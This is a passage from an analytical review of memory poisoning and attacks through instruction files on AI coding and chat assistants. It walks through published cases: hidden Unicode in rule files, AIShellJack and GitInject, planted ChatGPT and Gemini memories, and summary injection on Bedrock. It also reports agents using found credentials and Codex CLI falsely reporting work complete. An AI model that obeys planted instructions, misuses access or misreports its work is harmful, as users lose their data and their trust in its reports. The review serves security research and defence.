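The phrase means that an effect appeared at 20%, the lowest share in the experiment. Liu tested no shares between 0% and 20%, so some share in that range may be harmless. A 20% share is also more than a trace amount, since 23% of the trajectories the agent retrieved and read at that share were biased.

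There is little evidence that the effect is general. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a newer model, showed no effect, and neither did Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a single exploratory run. The abstract reports 11.45 for a second bias, towards answers that cite authorities, but that figure comes from one discontinued run, and 15 controlled runs all gave 0. The size of the length effect is also hard to interpret. Liu defines evaluator scores as between 0 and 1, and on that scale Γ could not exceed 1. The biased evaluator's choices averaged 298 words, compared with 290 for the clean ones. The stored answers did not need to be false, so the experiment shows a stylistic habit passing between agents in one older model and does not test poisoning.

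### Designs that limit what users share

Collaborative Memory (Rezazadeh et al., 2025) combines private and shared stores with permissions. *AIM* (2026) describes those permissions as a bipartite graph, with users on one side, agents on the other, and links that record who may use what. *Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) gives people roles in a shared workspace. Owners control the workspace and its memory, stewards can edit task specifications, and viewers can ask questions and add their own data but cannot change the shared original.

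Permissions like these reduce the number of people who can plant a shared entry, and they keep a bad private entry away from other users. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments with synthetic users in which separating the stores, or checking who owned an entry, stopped the system from returning one user's entries to another. This result concerns privacy, and an analyst with a steward's role would still have permission to edit a shared note.

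*Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes ShareMem, a system in which users share experience, meaning procedures for doing a task, while each user's preferences stay in a private store. For the patient count, the shared entry would explain how to run the query and include a reminder to look up what this user means by "last year". The agent would find that definition in the user's own store, and the software prevents it from opening anyone else's. The weak point is the writing step, where a language model is told to remove personal details from shared entries but may miss some.

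With four models, ShareMem raised the share of correct steps in web tasks by 2.35 to 4.10 percentage points over private memory alone. The gain disappeared in a test where nearly every user already had experience with the website. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) also describes the trade-off that ShareMem tries to avoid, in which pooling lessons raises task success but loses information about how each user wants the work done.

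Hu and colleagues report no tests with deliberately false entries for either ShareMem or Collaborative Memory, which they discuss as earlier work. Two of their experiments are still relevant to poisoning. In one, the advantage of shared over private memory fell from 4.7 points to 0.3 when they built the memories from an agent's own attempts, including its mistakes, instead of human demonstrations. Shared entries usually concerned the same website as the task, while private ones came from other sites, so the benefit of the shared entries depended more on their quality.

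The other experiment let agents see other users' preferences. Labels named the owner of each preference and marked it as a weak hint, and the instructions gave priority to the current user's preferences. The researchers then used a language model to audit failed tasks in which other users' preferences had been in the context. They confirmed that the agent had wrongly used another person's value in 235 of 6,809 failed service tasks and 166 of 4,904 failed coding tasks, or about 3% of each. With the model Gemma, the figure for failed coding tasks was 11%. Correctly labeling whose preference is whose therefore does not guarantee that the model will follow the labels.

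*GateMem* (2026) is a benchmark for shared memory, not a design. Its 91 simulated histories take place in hospitals, offices, universities and households, with about 13 people in each. At 2,218 points, someone asks the assistant a question that tests whether it answers authorised people correctly, withholds protected information from others, or keeps deleted information out of its answers. The summary score is

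U × (1 − A) × (1 − F),

where U is the share of legitimate questions that it answers fully, A is the rate of access violations and F is the rate at which it fails to honour a deletion. With GPT-5.4 and the whole history in the context, the medical score was 0.914 × 0.896 × 0.977, or about 0.80. In the office histories the same arrangement violated access rules in 34% of the relevant tests, and its score was 0.565. No method did consistently well on all three measures.

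The attackers in *GateMem* try to extract information, for instance by claiming that someone has delegated authority to them or by asking for a yes-or-no confirmation of a deleted fact. None tries to insert false information, so a system could score well and still be easy to poison. The benchmark rewards an assistant for using the latest value, such as a new appointment time. An assistant that does this reliably would probably also accept a false update from an authorised person.

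### Honest errors and attacks in the same store

The second user in the patient example could instead be a manager who wants admissions to look higher than they were and knows that a colleague will soon ask for last year's figure. If the manager asked the same question, with the same note that "last year" means the past 12 months, the agent would save the same record and code, and the colleague would get the same wrong answer. Someone inspecting the record could not tell whether its author was following a department's normal reporting practice or trying to mislead.

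Attackers can also use this route. Yang, Li and colleagues took both their systems from research on deliberate attacks. MINJA, the attack that uses only ordinary-looking queries, targets shared memory of the kind they tested in EHRAgent, and Patlan and colleagues used MURMUR to study one user poisoning a group's shared conversation. An attacker also has advantages that an honest user doesn't seek, such as choosing the wording, retrying after a failure and planting several entries that agree. A sanitiser that removes local preferences might keep a false claim that an attacker had phrased as a general fact.

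Access control works as intended in both versions of the patient example. The second user may write to the shared memory and the third may read it, and a hospital would have good reasons to grant both permissions. But the definition is right for one report and wrong for another, and permissions can't establish whether it answers the third user's question. Checking that requires someone who knows what both departments mean by a year, or a trusted glossary that the agent can consult. *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats the choice of which memories should become shared as a separate problem from access.

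An entry can also go out of date. *Not All Memories Are Equal* (2026) notes that an agent may retrieve a relevant memory that the team's current consensus has superseded, and proposes a system that resolves such conflicts and prefers memories that are still valid. This would help with an old scanner list, but it would help less if the analyst were allowed to record the team's consensus.

The right response to a bad entry depends on why someone wrote it. After an honest mistake, adding the missing limit, such as "for the rolling monthly report only", may be enough. After an attack, the company also has to examine everything else the account wrote, and it cannot trust any limits the attacker stated. Preventing the harm depends much less on motive. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), which concerns a store that a single agent writes for itself, argues that a defence built around an adversary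 does not limit contamination that arises without one. For example, if the assistant stated which definition of "last year" it had used, the third user would have a chance to catch the error whether the note came from the manager or from an honest colleague.

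## Tests of instruction files that coding assistants load automatically

Software teams also share guidance for AI assistants, usually in the project's repository, which holds the code and its history. A coding assistant reads and edits that code and can run commands on the programmer's computer. It also looks for an instruction file with a fixed name. Anthropic's Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md, Google's Gemini CLI reads GEMINI.md, OpenAI's Codex CLI reads AGENTS.md, and the code editor Cursor reads a folder of rule files. These files mostly contain routine instructions, and SC Media's *How AI coding assistants could be compromised via rules file* gives coding practices, formatting and the language of the replies as examples.

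*Takedown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examined eight coding agents. All eight keep their rule files in the project folder and insert the text into every request to the model, seven of them without notifying the user. An instruction file is therefore always loaded, like required knowledge in Elastic's assistant. Automatic loading makes a large difference. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) cites a study of open-source projects that kept their rules on AI contributions in a separate policy file, which agents opened in only 12 of 347 runs without a reminder.

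The assistant's software also gives the file more authority than an ordinary document. Anthropic's tool for automated code review instructs the model to "always read and follow" CLAUDE.md, according to Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026), in *GitInject*. They argue that this authority makes such files useful, since the assistant shouldn't be able to simply disregard a project's conventions. But the software grants it based on the file's name and location, without checking who wrote the text.

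Anyone who can commit changes to the repository can edit the instruction file. In some automated pipelines, even an outsider who proposes a change can supply the file. Programmers also copy rule files from strangers. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, My Shell*, took their rule files from a public collection that more than 33,000 GitHub users had starred.

A rule note in a shared monitoring tool, such as the analyst's sentence about the scanner, differs in several ways:

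| | Rule note in a monitoring tool | Instruction file in a repository |
|---|---|---|
| Who can write it | Colleagues who may edit the rule | Project members, authors of copied templates, sometimes outsiders |
| When the model reads it | When someone opens the rule or a tool fetches it | In every request |
| How the assistant should treat it | As background | As instructions from the operator |
| Likely harm | A wrong answer | Wrong code, or a harmful command that the assistant runs |

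One advantage of the repository is that it keeps earlier versions and records who made each change. Many teams also have a second person review changes before accepting them, but this works only if the reviewer can see what the file contains.

### The Rules File Backdoor

In March 2025, the security company Pillar Security showed that rule files can hide instructions in Unicode characters that are invisible on the screen but that the model still processes. *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor* (Karliner, 2025) describes this technique, which Pillar called the "Rules File Backdoor". According to ReversingLabs, another security company, the programmer in the demonstration asked for a simple web page, and the rule file contained hidden instructions to add a malicious script from an outside source.

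Neither Cursor nor GitHub accepted the flaw as its own. According to the timeline Paganini published in *Rules File Backdoor*, Pillar told Cursor about the flaw on 26 February. Cursor replied on 6 March that the risk was the users' responsibility, and kept to that position two days later, after Pillar sent a fuller demonstration. GitHub replied on 12 March that users are responsible for reviewing and accepting Copilot's suggestions.

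GitHub's answer is somewhat convincing here, because the script would appear in the finished page. A careful programmer could find it there without seeing the hidden instruction, although Karliner warns that such code can get past typical reviews. The answer is much less convincing for an assistant that runs commands, since a command may do damage before anyone reviews the code. The demonstration also doesn't show how often the attack works. Liu and colleagues note that the early industry reports relied on manual inspection of isolated examples.

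### AIShellJack: commands hidden in rule files

Liu and colleagues built AIShellJack, a test framework that plants an instruction in a rule file, gives the assistant an ordinary programming task and records the commands it runs. They wrote 314 planted instructions covering 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of the methods real intruders use. The harmful actions came from a public library that companies use to test their security software, and ranged from listing files to creating user accounts.

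The researchers added the instructions to five rule files from the public collection and paired each file with a suitable open-source project of 1,400 to 10,000 lines. They tested Cursor 1.2.2 and GitHub Copilot in Visual Studio Code 1.102, and asked each assistant to reorganise the code according to the rules. Both editors ran commands without asking for approval. Each test ran once and lasted at most three minutes.

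When Cursor chose the model itself, the attacks succeeded in 66.9% to 84.1% of cases, depending on the project. On one TypeScript project, the researchers compared editors and models:

| Editor | Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Chosen automatically | 83.4% |
| Cursor | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Cursor | Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% |
| GitHub Copilot | Claude 4 Sonnet | 52.2% |
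| GitHub Copilot | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% |

The study's breakdown of outcomes gives 73.9% instead of 76.8% for Cursor with Gemini. Both named models were less vulnerable in Copilot than in Cursor, so the software around the model affects the result, as it did in the memory experiments.

The success measure is generous because it counts any attack in which the assistant ran a command that partly matched the intended one, even if the attack didn't finish. Two researchers checked a sample of 339 results by hand and found that the automatic comparison was right in 99.1% of them. They also found that 89.6% of the successful attacks had carried out the whole intended action, so counting only complete attacks would lower the success rates by roughly a tenth.

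The rates also combine actions of very different seriousness. The assistant complied with 91.1% of the instructions to explore the system, which include many commands a programmer might run anyway, but with only 55.6% of the instructions to send data out. All 2,826 main test runs contained an attack, and without runs on clean rule files it is hard to tell how many of the exploratory commands the assistant would have run regardless.

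In a smaller test with 20 of the planted instructions, the programmer's request made little difference. The attack worked 15 to 19 times out of 20 under five different requests, including some that did not mention the rule file. The wording around the planted instruction mattered far more. One change to it reduced the successes to 0 out of 20, and another reduced them to 1. A different attacker could therefore have a much lower success rate against the same products, or a higher one after trying more wordings.

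The biggest condition on these results is automatic approval of commands. Liu and colleagues switched it on partly to make thousands of tests practical, and they say that programmers often do the same to save time. A programmer who had to approve each command would have a chance to stop the attack. This isn't complete protection, because an assistant can also write the harmful command into the project's code, where it would run when somebody started the program. When the researchers tested this on one project, 88.2% of the attempts produced code containing the planted command.

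### GitInject: a proposed change that instructs its own reviewer

In AIShellJack, the programmer has already brought the bad file into the project. Isbarov and colleagues tested a case where nobody on the project has accepted it. On GitHub, an outsider can propose a change to a project through a *pull request*, and many projects automatically start an AI review of each proposal. The assistant runs on a temporary machine, in a copy of the project with the proposed change applied. If the proposal includes a CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md or GEMINI.md, the assistant loads the file as project instructions before it looks at anything else in the proposal, so an outsider can write instructions for the assistant that reviews their code.

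In September 2026, a GitHub search by Isbarov and colleagues found about 30,300 workflow files that referred to Anthropic's review tool alone. The search indicates how common such tools are, but not how many projects are vulnerable. Many of the projects may accept no outside proposals or may require a person to approve each run, and the researchers studied only pipelines that start without approval.

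The GitInject framework creates a real repository, submits the proposal, waits for the pipeline to finish and deletes the repository. It uses live runs rather than a simulation because details of the machine often determine whether an attack works. In a comparison of three simulators, one missed 10 of the 14 attacks that had succeeded in live runs, and the other two missed all 14.

In one comparison, an assistant used the same model to review the same flawed code with and without a planted instruction file. It reported a security flaw without the file but left it out with the file in place, so the file very probably caused the omission. The analyst's sentence about the scanner does similar damage, because it also leads an assistant to leave out something a colleague needed to know.

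The other comparison placed the same instruction either in the instruction file or in the proposal's description, which the assistant reads as ordinary outside text. The researchers tested each model with two attacks, one aimed at the review and one at the pipeline's access credentials. They ran each attack five times, and the result never varied across the five runs.

| Model | Attacks that worked from the description | Attacks that worked from the instruction file |
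|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

Seven models followed both planted files, making 14 successful attacks. In ten of these, the same instruction failed when placed in the description. Most of the models had apparently been trained to resist instructions in a stranger's description, but that training gave little protection when the software presented the same words as the project's own instructions.

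Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both files, while the older models from the same companies did not. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Gemini model in the test, followed both. Two attacks per model are too few to establish a trend, and the experiment doesn't show why Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted.

Five identical runs also leave a lot of uncertainty. The researchers calculate that five successes are compatible with a true success rate as low as 56.6%, and zero successes with a rate as high as 43.4%. They also tried ten rewordings of each attack on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every version worked from the instruction file and none worked from the description, so the result doesn't depend on one particular wording. The two file attacks also worked in all five runs on pipelines the researchers set up on GitLab and Hugging Face, two other sites that host shared projects.

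An instruction file in a rejected proposal affects only the review of that proposal. If the maintainers accept the proposal, the file's instructions apply from then on to every assistant used in the repository. An assistant that does not report a problem during the review may make acceptance more likely.

### Markdown Is Not a Firewall: a rules file as a safeguard

Companies also use these files defensively, to tell assistants what they must not do. Dhuri tested whether this works, and deposited the hypotheses and analysis code in an online archive before the main run. The 278-word rules file covered matters such as handling money, passwords and dates. Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenCode (an open-source agent running a DeepSeek model) worked on up to 20 small projects with the rules file, no file, or a neutral file of about the same length.

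All the agents except Gemini CLI also faced four kinds of boundary, and the rules file for each kind had one extra rule about it:

- The approved service refuses a request, but an older route marked "do not use" would finish the job.
- The agent's own credentials don't work, but a more powerful token and a destructive command are within reach.
- Something that the agent reads during its task tells it to send its access token to another address.
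- A file in the project recommends an outside software package that the task does not need.

Each agent was tested on each boundary in five projects, which gave 15 runs per boundary with each kind of file. Dhuri switched off the agents' own requests for permission. For the first three boundaries, the plan included a *gate*, a simple filter that blocks and logs forbidden requests without using a model to make decisions.

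In 90 runs behind the gate, agents tried to cross a boundary in only five, three without the rules file and two with it. All five were OpenCode runs, and the gate blocked every attempt. Dhuri concludes that the file acted as unenforced advice, which each agent interpreted in its own way.

However, the experiment could not show whether the file changes what agents do at those three boundaries. Dhuri had meant to run the agents both with and without the gate, but because of a script error, the runs with the rules file and those with no file all had the gate on, so no crossing could succeed. Attempts could still be compared, but the difference, three against two, is far too small to mean anything. The gate also removed the planted instruction from one of the five projects in the third test, so six of those 30 runs never contained it.

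Only the runs with the neutral file had no gate. A forbidden request reached the test service in 7 of those 45 runs, and the service refused it in three of the seven. The recommended package was the only boundary that had no gate in any run. No agent added the package in the 15 runs with the rules file or the 15 without any file, so there was no bad behaviour for the file to prevent.

Two other results suggest that the rules file did influence the agents. In all five runs without it, OpenCode used the powerful token it had found, and it did so in four of five runs with the neutral file. With the rules file, which forbade this, OpenCode tried to use the token only once, and the gate stopped the token from reaching the service. As Dhuri says, five runs are too few to prove an effect.

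In the other, harmful result, Codex CLI passed 99.0% of Dhuri's hidden tests without the instruction file but only 67.7% with it, while the other three agents' pass rates changed by less than 2.5 percentage points. The file required a safeguard against processing the same request twice. Codex CLI added it to parts of the program where the task had not asked for it, and the hidden tests then failed. This was a defensible interpretation, because the file also told agents to choose the strictest reading of anything ambiguous. In 11 of its 36 steps with the file, Codex CLI reported the work complete although it had failed more than half of the hidden tests.

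### Weak as a safeguard, useful to an attacker

A file can be a poor safeguard and still be useful to an attacker because a safeguard has to work every time, while an attack may need to work only once. Suppose an assistant follows a given line in its instruction file on two thirds of the occasions when the line applies, independently each time. Over five occasions, a protective rule holds throughout with probability

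(2/3)⁵ ≈ 0.13,

while a harmful instruction takes effect at least once with probability

1 − (1/3)⁵ ≈ 0.996.

Dhuri bases the two thirds on a study called ContextCov, in which compliance was 67.0% when agents received a project's rules only as text. But models probably refuse harmful instructions more often than they ignore formatting rules, so the second figure is likely too high for a real attack.

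A protective rule also tends to matter just when breaking it would get the task done, as with OpenCode and the token. A planted instruction may not conflict with the task in this way, because an assistant can leave a finding out of its review and still appear to have finished the job.

GitInject gives good evidence that attackers can manipulate coding assistants through automatically loaded instruction files, because it compared runs with and without the file and tested the same text in another location. AIShellJack covers many more kinds of harmful action but does not make these comparisons. Both studies apply to assistants that act without asking for approval.

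There is less evidence that the files are weak safeguards. Dhuri's experiment could not measure this weakness at three boundaries and had nothing to measure at the fourth. Its strongest support is the Codex CLI result, which shows that agents can interpret the same line very differently. A company can't rely on a rule whose meaning depends on the product. Even there, the problem was too much obedience. Dhuri also cites an experiment by Xu and Wu in which Claude Code and Codex CLI followed an out-of-date instruction file in about 90% of their choices unless the researchers added one sentence. Instruction files can evidently influence an assistant strongly without being dependable at a security boundary.

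Dhuri's low number of attempts does not contradict GitInject either. Dhuri planted the harmful instructions in ordinary material such as documentation, code comments and data files, never in the rules file. Most models in GitInject also resisted instructions from ordinary text.

### Product versions and changed defaults

Most of these percentages describe products that have since changed. AIShellJack tested Cursor 1.2.2 with models from the first half of 2025. Liu, Zhao and colleagues' later article, *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026), describes a flaw in Cursor 1.7 and earlier, in which automatically loaded rule files could combine with permissive settings to run commands. It also lists cases in Claude Code and other products where a project's settings file caused commands to run before the user saw a warning. Vendors can fix these flaws with an update,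 but it is harder to stop a model from following a file that the software instructs it to obey.

Isbarov and colleagues told GitHub, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google about their results before publishing, and they warn that any of the results may have changed in response. By default, Google's published review pipeline does not give outsiders' proposals access to the project's secrets, so the researchers switched it to a documented alternative that does. The theft of the Gemini key depends on that setting, but they say the attack on the review's judgement does not.

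Lee and colleagues did not name the eight agents they examined, so readers cannot check which of them now notify the user when they load a rule file. Dhuri ran the most recent tests, on 24 and 25 October 2026, using Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Neither GitInject nor AIShellJack tested a planted instruction file on those models.

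## Demonstrations and recorded cases in deployed assistants

Researchers have planted false documents and memories in several commercial assistants and shown that later answers changed. They used test data or their own accounts, so their results establish that an attack was possible on a particular product at a particular time. There is much less evidence that outsiders have tried this on real users, and most of it comes from one Microsoft study of promotional links.

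### A false report in Microsoft 365 Copilot

The demonstration closest to the running example concerns Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions from documents on the company's shared drive. *ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the attacker is an employee who can share documents with coworkers but has no special access to theirs. In the paper's example, a saleswoman writes a false sales report, and an executive then asks Copilot how the company's fleece jackets are selling.

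At first, Copilot gave Bob the claims from both Eve's false report and the genuine one, with a link to each, and the contradiction would probably have made him suspicious. Eve then added a sentence claiming that her report took precedence over all others, and Copilot used only her report, wherever the sentence appeared in the document. When she also asked, on privacy grounds, that nobody cite the document, Copilot left out the link. Finally, she labelled her report confidential, and Copilot refused to answer Bob's question, even though the genuine report was still available.

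The failed first attempt gives some reason to think the analyst's sentence might fail too, since it also makes a false claim without giving any instructions. But Copilot had an honest report as well as Eve's, and the company may have no other text about that range of addresses.

RoyChowdhury and colleagues list several wordings that they tested but don't report how often each one worked. Eve's report gives sales of $1.1 million for the northern region, but the sample answer that Copilot supposedly based on her report alone gives the genuine figure of $11.1 million. Perhaps Copilot mixed the two reports, or the researchers reconstructed the answers afterwards.

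They also measured timing by asking the same question repeatedly and noting when the answer changed. With 100 accurate documents on the subject and one false one, the false information took effect after 74 seconds. With 500 accurate and 50 false documents, it took 406 seconds. Deletions were also delayed. Copilot kept using a deleted report for about 42 seconds and cited it with a link that no longer opened. If Eve kept the document and removed only the false text, Copilot kept using that text for about 74 seconds. In both cases, the old text stayed in Copilot's index until the next update.

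Eve's deleted report can mislead Bob only if he asks Copilot in the short time before the index updates. The greater danger is that he saves Copilot's answer in a document of his own, which stays in the index after Eve's report is gone. Copilot can then retrieve Bob's document for other colleagues long afterward, and they will see the false claim as coming from an executive.

RoyChowdhury and colleagues report no reply or fix from Microsoft. They suggest defences including Prompt Shield, a Microsoft tool that checks retrieved documents for attacks, but warn that even an accurate detector will miss some. They measured their timings in 2024 on libraries of a few hundred documents, so the results may not hold for a large company or for Copilot today.

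### False memories in ChatGPT and Gemini

Security researcher Johann Rehberger began testing ChatGPT's memory soon after OpenAI introduced it. His article *ChatGPT*, on the website Embrace the Red, describes three ways outside text could write to that memory. In the clearest demonstration, the user mentioned a Google Doc that contained a list of false facts and instructions to remember them. ChatGPT saved each fact as a separate memory and used them in a new conversation. Text in an uploaded image could also write to memory.

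The attack was less reliable through web pages. ChatGPT read the page but at first did not call its memory tool. Rehberger found two workarounds, each of which succeeded a few times. He concluded that OpenAI had added some protection for browsing but none for documents or images.

The user in these tests only mentioned a document or uploaded a picture. However, ChatGPT displayed the notice "Memory updated", which the user could click to see what had changed. The night-shift colleague gets no such notice when an analyst edits a saved search. Rehberger could also plant dozens of memories at once or have ChatGPT delete all the existing ones.

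Rehberger reported the problem in May 2024. OpenAI accepted that the behaviour occurred but closed the report as a "model safety issue" rather than a security vulnerability. Rehberger disagreed because outside text could alter the user's profile data, which affects every later conversation. OpenAI's position resembles the replies that Cursor and GitHub later gave about hidden text in rule files.

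In June, he sent OpenAI a more serious demonstration, which he published in September as Embrace the Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. This time the stored memory was an instruction. When the user asked ChatGPT to read a web page or document, hidden text in it planted a memory that applied to all later chats. ChatGPT's Mac app then sent the user's messages and ChatGPT's replies to a server that Rehberger controlled. It did this by loading an invisible image from that server and including the conversation in the request.

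OpenAI already knew about the image technique, which Rehberger had reported in April 2023. In December 2023 it added a check to the web version of ChatGPT, but the check ran separately in each app, and the new Mac and Android apps came out without it. OpenAI fixed the Mac app in September 2024 with version 1.2024.247. The fix stopped the app from sending conversations out through images, but a web page or document could still make ChatGPT store memories, and Embrace the Red advised users to keep checking what it had stored about them.

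Google protected Gemini's memory more strictly. Gemini generally didn't call sensitive tools, including the one that saves memories, while it was processing outside content. Embrace the Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* describes how Rehberger got past this restriction by spreading the attack over two turns. The user uploads a document and asks for a summary. Hidden text in the document makes Gemini end the summary with a friendly question and an instruction to save certain facts if the user gives an ordinary reply such as "yes". When the user replies, Gemini treats the instruction as the user's own request.

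In the demonstration, Gemini saved a false memory that the user was 102 years old and believed the earth was flat. Rehberger then asked Gemini how old he was to confirm that it used the false memory. For the attack to work, the user had to upload a file, ask for a summary and send a reply. When Gemini saved the memory, it showed a notice with a link to the page of saved information. At that time, only subscribers to the paid Gemini Advanced service had the memory feature.

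Rehberger reported the attack in December 2024. Google judged its likelihood and impact to be low, though it did not rule out a fix by the product team. That judgement is reasonable for a single user who receives a strange document and may notice what happened, but less reasonable for a document that thousands of people ask Gemini to summarise, since its author only has to write the hidden text once.

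Rehberger had reported the underlying two-turn technique to Google more than a year earlier. In an earlier version, the attacker's instructions made Gemini put private data into a link to an outside website. According to Techzine, Google responded by restricting how Gemini displays such links, and did nothing more about the technique once there was no other known way to get the data out.

OpenAI and Google both dealt with data theft before the planting of false text. That order is understandable, but preventing data theft doesn't stop false facts. The analyst's sentence causes harm inside the company even if no data reaches an attacker.

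### A session summary on Amazon Bedrock

ChatGPT and Gemini called a tool to save each memory. *When AI Remembers Too Much* (October 2025), from Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, shows an attack on memory that the software writes automatically at the end of a conversation. Researchers Royce Lu and Jay Chen built a travel assistant with Amazon Bedrock Agents and kept Amazon's standard prompts.

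When a conversation ends, the service has a model summarise the user's goals and what the assistant did. The service adds this summary to the assistant's instructions in later conversations, and developers can keep summaries for up to 365 days. An outsider can attack the service by persuading the user to give the assistant a link to a web page. In the demonstration, the page was a guide to American national parks that contained text hidden from visitors.

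The hidden text imitated the markers that show the summarising model where a conversation starts and stops, so part of the text appeared to belong to the model's own instructions. The model then copied the attacker's orders into the summary. The user noticed nothing because the assistant still answered the question about parks. In later conversations, the assistant read the orders as part of its instructions and used its web tool to send the user's conversation history to the attacker's server.

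Each user had a separate memory, so the attack affected only the person who submitted the link. Lu and Chen attribute it to prompt injection in general, which has no complete solution, rather than to a vulnerability in Amazon's platform.

Amazon welcomed the research but replied that developers can easily prevent the attack by turning on Bedrock Guardrails with its policy against prompt attacks. Lu and Chen had left Guardrails off, so their demonstration shows what can happen when a developer enables memory but overlooks the separate protection. It does not test Amazon's claim. Palo Alto Networks also has a commercial interest, since the article recommends its own security product alongside Amazon's.

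### Microsoft's email assistant

In April 2025, Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, published *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, a classification of failures in AI agents that includes a case study of memory poisoning in an email assistant. Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) describes the classification as a continuation of earlier work, including the project with MITRE that became ATLAS.

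According to Evoke Security's summary of the case, an assistant that organises mail keeps its rules for doing so in memory. If an attacker sends instructions that end up among those rules, the assistant may forward sensitive messages to the attacker. The user only has to let the assistant handle incoming mail. A planted rule would also be hard to recognise, because a genuine rule might also forward certain messages to a certain person.

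Microsoft's red team ran the test itself to illustrate a danger, so there was no outside vendor to reply or issue a fix. Microsoft did not present it as an attack on customers. In *AI Agents Fail in Novel Ways, Put Businesses at Risk* (2025), Pete Bryan of the red team names memory poisoning as one of the more immediate problems in the taxonomy. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) describes the original taxonomy as "largely forward-looking" and based on interviews, threat modelling and early experience. The case is therefore closer to the later laboratory tests of email agents, such as GhostWriter, than to Rehberger's attacks on products in public use.

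### Later demonstrations and shared company systems

Research on attacks against ChatGPT's memory continued after OpenAI's fix of September 2024. *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT*, from the security company Tenable, describes an attack through ChatGPT's web browsing. A second model, SearchGPT, reads the pages and has no access to the user's memories, presumably to limit the damage a malicious page can do. Tenable's researchers got around this separation by having SearchGPT include instructions in its answer, which ChatGPT then followed. This let them plant memories and extract existing ones.

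Tenable's *HackedGPT* lists seven vulnerabilities and techniques in ChatGPT, including persistence and the theft of personal information. An attacker without a website can use a comment under a popular article, if a reader then asks ChatGPT to summarise the page. Tenable first tried to contact OpenAI in December 2024, and its advisory states that no solution was in place.

Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes another attack on ChatGPT. Like Rehberger's first attack, it starts with a document that the user chooses to share. The document contains legitimate-looking instructions, which ChatGPT stores. From then on, ChatGPT carries out the attacker's task before it answers any question. In Radware's demonstration, the task was to leak data.

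Each of these ChatGPT memories belongs to a single user. A finding from April 2026 comes closer to shared company memory. Unit 42 found that the starter toolkit for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a platform on which companies build and run agents, gives each agent it automatically sets up access to other agents' data. SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock ‘Agent God Mode’* explains that the permissions cover the company's whole Amazon account, so any agent can read and poison every other agent's memory. An intruder who took over a minor internal chatbot could then plant memories in an agent that handles customers' money.

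Amazon replied that the automatically created roles "should never be used in a production system". It is not known whether companies follow this advice. The finding shows that agents had permission to alter each other's memories, but nobody has reported an attacker using that permission.

A scenario from Microsoft resembles the analyst's description more closely. A finance team builds an agent to help check suppliers' invoices and connects it to an outside service that validates bank details. The team's service owner reviews and approves the service, but nobody does a separate security review. Later, a developer at the service issues an update that poisons the tool's description. As with the shared saved search, people have already approved the tool and have no particular reason to reread its description.

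Microsoft says the scenario reflects techniques that the security company Invariant Labs disclosed in April 2025, and that these have appeared in 2026 against a growing range of company agents. The finance team appears to be an illustration rather than a real customer.

None of these accounts describes a poisoned saved-search description or a poisoned note on a detection rule.

### Promotional prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons

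Microsoft's February 2026 study of AI Recommendation Poisoning is the best record of poisoning attempts by outsiders. Most major assistants accept a prompt as part of a web address, so a button on a company's blog can open ChatGPT or Copilot with a prefilled request to summarise the page. Some companies add a request that the assistant remember them as a trusted source or recommend them first.

When the user clicks, the assistant receives both requests as the user's own message. This gives the company an advantage over the author of a poisoned document. Microsoft lists separating users' instructions from outside content among its protections for Copilot, but here the company's instruction arrives as part of the user's message.

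Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic and found about 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health, finance and legal services. All of the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. The most aggressive prompts were meant to store whole passages of advertising, with product features and selling points.

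The researchers traced the practice to free software that adds such buttons to a website. Its makers promote it as a way to "build presence in AI memory". A marketing department can therefore adopt the technique without knowing how an assistant's memory works, and might not think of it as an attack.

The figures count distinct prompts, regardless of how many inboxes each one reached. Microsoft doesn't state how many links its researchers examined, so the figures can't be used to estimate how common the prompts were among AI links in general. Email traffic also wouldn't include buttons that appeared only on web pages.

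Microsoft reports that every prompt contained a phrase such as "remember" or "in future conversations". This may be partly because of how the researchers selected links. The search queries Microsoft published for its customers match words like these, and if the researchers selected links in a similar way, they would have missed prompts worded differently.

A prompt also has to pass through several steps before it changes anyone's decision, and Microsoft has figures for only the beginning:

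| Step | Evidence in Microsoft's study |
|---|---|
| A company writes a prompt and puts it in a link | About 50 prompts from 31 companies |
| Somebody receives the link by email | Yes, but no number of recipients |
| The recipient clicks on it | No figure |
| The assistant stores the memory | Varied between assistants and over time; no figure |
| A later recommendation changes | No figure |

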